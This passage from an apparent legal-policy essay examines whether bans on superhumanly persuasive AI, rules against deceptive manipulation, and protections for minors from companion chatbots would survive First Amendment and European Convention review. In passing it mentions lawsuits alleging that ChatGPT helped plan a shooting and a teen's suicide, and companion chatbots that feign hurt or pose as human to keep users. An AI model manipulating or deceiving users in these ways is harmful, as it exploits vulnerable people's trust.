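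AI companies continue to use the free-speech defence. Stanger and Schneier report that OpenAI raised it when the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his suicide, and that xAI told a federal court in Colorado in 2026 that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is expressive. OpenAI is also using it against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects legislators and other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a guide.

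The Supreme Court has not decided whether chatbot output is speech, but its ruling on human conversation in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) may matter most to a ban on superhumanly persuasive AI. Colorado had banned conversion therapy for minors, which tries to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor whose only method was talking, challenged the law, and eight of the nine justices sided with her. The Court held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts had reviewed it too leniently. A state cannot avoid close review of a law that restricts someone's speech by arguing that the law mostly regulates conduct.

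Counselling of this kind is an attempt to change someone through conversation, so *Chiles* makes it harder for a government to argue that persuasion is "conduct". The case doesn't settle the question for AI, because Chiles is a person with rights of her own.

### Restricting speech because it persuades

If courts treat a chatbot's words as speech, supporters of a capability ban face a serious problem in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. Vermont pharmacies sold data companies records of what each doctor prescribed. Drug manufacturers used the data to choose which doctors to visit and to tailor the sales pitch to each one. Vermont thought this led doctors to prescribe expensive brand-name drugs, so it barred the use of the records for marketing without the doctor's consent. Researchers, journalists and the state itself could still use them.

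The Supreme Court (2011) struck down Vermont's law six to three. The state had argued that the marketing strongly influenced doctors. The Court replied that, unless the circumstances were very different, "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". It reasoned that if doctors changed their prescriptions, they did so because they found the sales representatives convincing, and that Vermont was free to respond with its own arguments.

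The Athens Roundtable proposal would repeat much of what Vermont did, because it also targets persuasion that draws on records of people's behaviour.

Supporters of a ban can distinguish it from the Vermont law in *Sorrell*. Vermont singled out one group of speakers on one side of a debate, while a limit on persuasive ability would apply whichever side a chatbot argued. The sales pitches in *Sorrell* were also aimed at doctors, who are experts and can refuse to see a salesperson. Three justices dissented in the case. Justice Breyer wrote that the law affected speech only by withholding data that could help companies produce better sales messages, which he saw as ordinary regulation of business.

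These differences might let a rule on data survive, but probably not a limit on persuasiveness, because the only purpose of such a limit is to control how words affect readers. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court held that listeners' reactions to speech are not a content-neutral basis for regulating it.

Salib suggests a way around this for dangerous outputs. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open because the city's aim was to prevent crime nearby, not to suppress the films. He argues that the purpose of a rule against chatbots giving out chemical weapons recipes would likewise be to prevent deaths, not to suppress ideas. That works for weapons because a nerve gas recipe is dangerous whether or not the reader agrees with it. But a persuasive argument has no effect unless someone agrees with it,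 so the government can't separate the harm from the message in the same way.

### Lies and unequal influence

A ban aimed at falsehood might fare better, though American law protects many lies. In 2007, Xavier Alvarez falsely told a local water board that he had won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law against such claims. The Supreme Court struck down that law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The six justices in the majority disagreed about which level of scrutiny applied, but none accepted that falsity alone strips a statement of all protection.

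Laws against fraud and defamation remain valid because they require more than a false statement, usually harm and a guilty state of mind as well. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects these exceptions to free-speech protection to apply to AI too. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone could therefore expose its maker to a lawsuit, even if the First Amendment protects most of what it writes.

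Courts protect some false statements because people who fear punishment might also keep quiet about things that are true and valuable. Salib argues that if a chatbot has no right to speak, there is no constitutional problem if it keeps quiet. But the chatbot's users would still lose something if fear of heavy fines led a company to make it avoid whole subjects.

The argument about unequal power conflicts with *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). Congress had restricted corporate spending on political messages near an election, partly on the theory that corporate wealth could distort public debate. The Supreme Court rejected that theory by five votes to four. Since 1976 it has refused to let the government restrict some people's political speech to increase the relative influence of others. A law defended on the ground that a few owners of AI systems would persuade too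 many people would be hard to distinguish from the restrictions the Court has rejected.

The Court has been more willing to let Congress require companies that control access to an audience to carry other speakers. In two Turner Broadcasting cases in the 1990s, it applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, and eventually upheld it. A law that required large chatbot companies to let users connect a warden of their choice, the second AI that warns them of manipulation, looks more like that rule than like a ban, because it would add warnings for people to read without blocking what the chatbot says.

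### The government's best routes

A government could try to regulate a chatbot as a product. A design rule might require an app to check users' ages or let them delete their history, regardless of what the chatbot says. This becomes difficult when the design and the words are hard to separate, as with a companion chatbot programmed to sound hurt when its user logs off. Courts disagree about similar questions in social media. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes an August ruling by a federal court in San Jose. According to the article, the ruling protects a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. Technology companies reject this approach, and their trade group NetChoice argues that after *Chiles* states can no longer relabel speech as conduct.

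A ban would be easier to defend if it covered only commercial speech, which is mainly advertising. The government may ban misleading commercial speech. To restrict truthful commercial speech, it must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. Volokh and colleagues accept that some AI output may count as commercial advertising, for instance when a system is closely integrated with personalised advertisements. A shopping assistant that secretly promotes a sponsor's washing machine would probably qualify, but a chatbot's opinions on immigration would not, even if the company charges for them.

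Fraud law shows the difference between a precise rule and a broad precaution. North Carolina once presumed that professional fundraisers' fees were unreasonable if they kept too much of the money, and the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1988. But in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court allowed a fraud case against fundraisers who kept 85 cents of every dollar while leading donors to believe that much of it went to veterans. The state could punish the deception but could not use a number as a stand-in for it. A legal limit of 12 percentage points on persuasive effect would also use a number as a stand-in for deception.

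The government has a stronger interest in restricting speech when it is protecting children, but its power to do so is still limited. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes some pornographic websites check that visitors are adults. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law only incidentally burdened adults, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. In 2004 it had applied a stricter test to a federal law with a similar purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

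*Paxton* concerned material that is obscene for minors, which they have no right to see. Persuasion is not in that category. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed that the games correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. *Chiles* also involved minors, and the Oxford Human Rights Hub's commentary *Chiles v. Salazar* criticises the ruling for weakening states' power to protect them from harmful therapy.

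Finally, a government could look for a rule that does not depend on content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would shut TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral and used intermediate scrutiny. Congress had feared that China would collect data on 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw, but the Court relied only on the concern about data collection. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this because people may disagree about whether something is covert manipulation or editorial discretion.

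A general privacy law could take the same approach by limiting what AI companies may do with personal data for any purpose. The Supreme Court suggested in *Sorrell* that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure of the records in only a few narrow circumstances. But personal data adds little to AI's persuasive effect in a conversation about policy, so a privacy law might be easy to defend in court and still leave AI almost as persuasive as before.

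A limit on the speed and length of replies would reduce persuasiveness much more. Although it looks neutral, like a limit on loudspeaker volume, a court might apply strict scrutiny if it recognised that the two limits have different purposes. Volume limits reduce noise regardless of what is broadcast, whereas the government would be restricting fast replies because they contain more arguments.

### Three model laws

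Suppose Congress is considering three bills, and opponents promise to challenge whichever one passes.

The first, a release ban, forbids companies from offering the public an AI system that shifts opinions by more than 12 points in an official test. The second bans deceptive manipulation, which means knowingly using a chatbot to deceive people about important facts in order to get their money or their agreement to a contract. The third protects minors by forbidding a companion chatbot to claim to be human or to suffer when a user under 18 leaves, and by requiring its maker to take reasonable steps to find out users' ages.

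| Bill | Under strict scrutiny | Under intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails |
| Ban on deceptive manipulation | Probably passes | Passes |
| Rule for minors | Uncertain | Probably passes |

Laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. To defend the release ban, the government could argue that it has a compelling interest in protecting elections, and that AI labels are no substitute because they don't seem to make messages less persuasive.

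The evidence of harm would be weaker. The experiments show that AI changes opinions, but not that people are worse off, and the effects on policy opinions often fade within months. The challengers could also propose wardens as a less restrictive alternative, since a warden warns the user without restricting what the AI says. Above all, the bill would ban systems that persuade people with the truth. Limiting the ban to the days before an election wouldn't make it constitutional, since the Court held in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966) that a state could not make it a crime for a newspaper to urge people how to vote on election day.

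The release ban would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, because that test requires the government's aim to be unrelated to suppressing speech. The bill's best chance is for the courts to adopt Salib's view that AI output is like the speech of a foreigner abroad. The government might then need only a legitimate reason to defeat claims by listeners. The pharmacist could still object that the ban took away her tool for writing, and Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny to that claim.

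**The ban on deceptive manipulation** is the most likely to survive, because it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's words count as speech. Congress can easily regulate them if they don't, and even if they do, the ban covers little beyond fraud and misleading advertising, which the government may already punish. But it leaves out a lot. For example, it would not stop a chatbot from falsely telling voters that a candidate had been arrested. If Congress extended the ban to political lies, it would be much more vulnerable under *Alvarez*, and judges would worry about officials deciding what is true in the middle of a campaign.

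**The rule for minors** comes second. It covers specific behaviour and leaves adults free to use any companion, although they may have to prove their age. Challengers would rely on *Brown* and *Chiles* to argue that a chatbot's statements, such as "I'll miss you", are speech. The government would answer that the bill is neutral on viewpoint and that a chatbot's claim to be human is false. The ban on claiming to be human is therefore more likely to survive than the ban on claiming to suffer. A broader bill that forbade chatbots to persuade children of anything would probably fail.

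### Europe's balancing test

European judges weigh benefits against harms. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". Because the text explicitly covers receiving information, a chatbot's user doesn't need to rely on a precedent for that right, such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the US case about the *Peking Review*.

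Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on free expression that have a basis in law, pursue a listed aim such as protecting health or the rights of others, and are "necessary in a democratic society". To meet the last condition, the government must have relevant and sufficient reasons, and the restriction must be proportionate to its aim. The European Court of Human Rights usually gives countries wide discretion over advertising but little over political speech. EU laws such as the AI Act must also respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects free expression at least as strongly as the Convention does.

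The most useful precedent for a ban on persuasive AI is *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013). The broadcasters' clearance body refused a campaign group's television advertisement because British law prohibits paid political advertising on television and radio. The group argued that the ban was too broad because it applied all year and to small charities as well as rich parties.

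The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. It accepted Britain's aim of stopping wealthy groups from buying influence over public debate, which is close to the aim that failed in *Citizens United*. It also gave weight to the power of broadcasting, which has an immediate effect and reaches people in the privacy of their homes. British politicians and judges had examined the ban thoroughly and concluded that exceptions for small groups would invite abuse and endless disputes. The group could still use newspapers, posters, demonstrations and the internet.

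This helps supporters of a capability ban considerably. It shows that a European government may restrict political speech partly because a medium is unusually powerful, without proving that any particular message did harm. A chatbot that beats world-champion debaters seems at least as powerful as a 30-second advertisement, and it also reaches people at home.

But the British ban restricted only one paid channel, not the message itself, whereas a release ban would remove a tool that people use for homework and medical questions as well as politics. The judges also thought that broadcasting had more impact than the internet, where people choose what to look at, and people likewise choose to open a chatbot. Eight judges opposed even the narrower British ban, so a general release ban would be legally risky. The court had also ruled against Switzerland in 2001 and Norway in 2008 for blocking or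 punishing political advertisements on television, so *Animal Defenders* does not give states general permission for such bans.

A ban on paid AI conversations with voters would have a much better chance, as long as campaigners could still publish the same arguments elsewhere. The other two American bills would probably be lawful in Europe too, because they restrict little that could count as a contribution to public debate.

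### Freedom of thought

Some human-rights lawyers think this discussion should start from freedom of thought instead of free speech. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, and governments may limit only the outward expression of religion or belief. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations' expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes freedom from "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts. If a chatbot can alter thoughts in that way, a government may have a duty to restrict it, and the company's right to free speech can't outweigh freedom of thought, which has no exceptions.

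Critics reply that this argument depends entirely on what "impermissible" means. Good teachers also alter thoughts, so someone still has to separate acceptable influence from the rest, which is the original problem of defining manipulation. Making the right absolute raises the stakes of drawing that line but doesn't make it any clearer. Critics also fear giving this task to the state, which has often been the main threat to freedom of thought. The US Supreme Court invoked that freedom against the state in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), when it held that a man could keep obscene films at home because the government has no business controlling people's minds. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) similarly argues that protecting AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what answers AI may give.

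The European Court of Human Rights has distinguished acceptable from improper persuasion in a case about religion. Greece convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism after he visited a neighbour and tried to convert her. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the court accepted that a country may punish improper methods, such as brainwashing or pressure on people in distress. But it found that Greece had violated his freedom of religion because the Greek courts had not shown that he had used such methods.

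Five years later, in *Larissis v. Greece*, the court considered air force officers who had tried to convert both civilians and airmen under their command. It upheld the convictions that concerned the airmen, who could not easily walk away from a superior, and rejected those that concerned the civilians. By that reasoning, an unfamiliar chatbot that argues with someone about taxes for 14 minutes is like an officer talking to a civilian, however good its arguments are. An AI companion that a lonely teenager has talked to every night for two years may be more like an officer talking to an airman, because the teenager may also find it hard to walk away.
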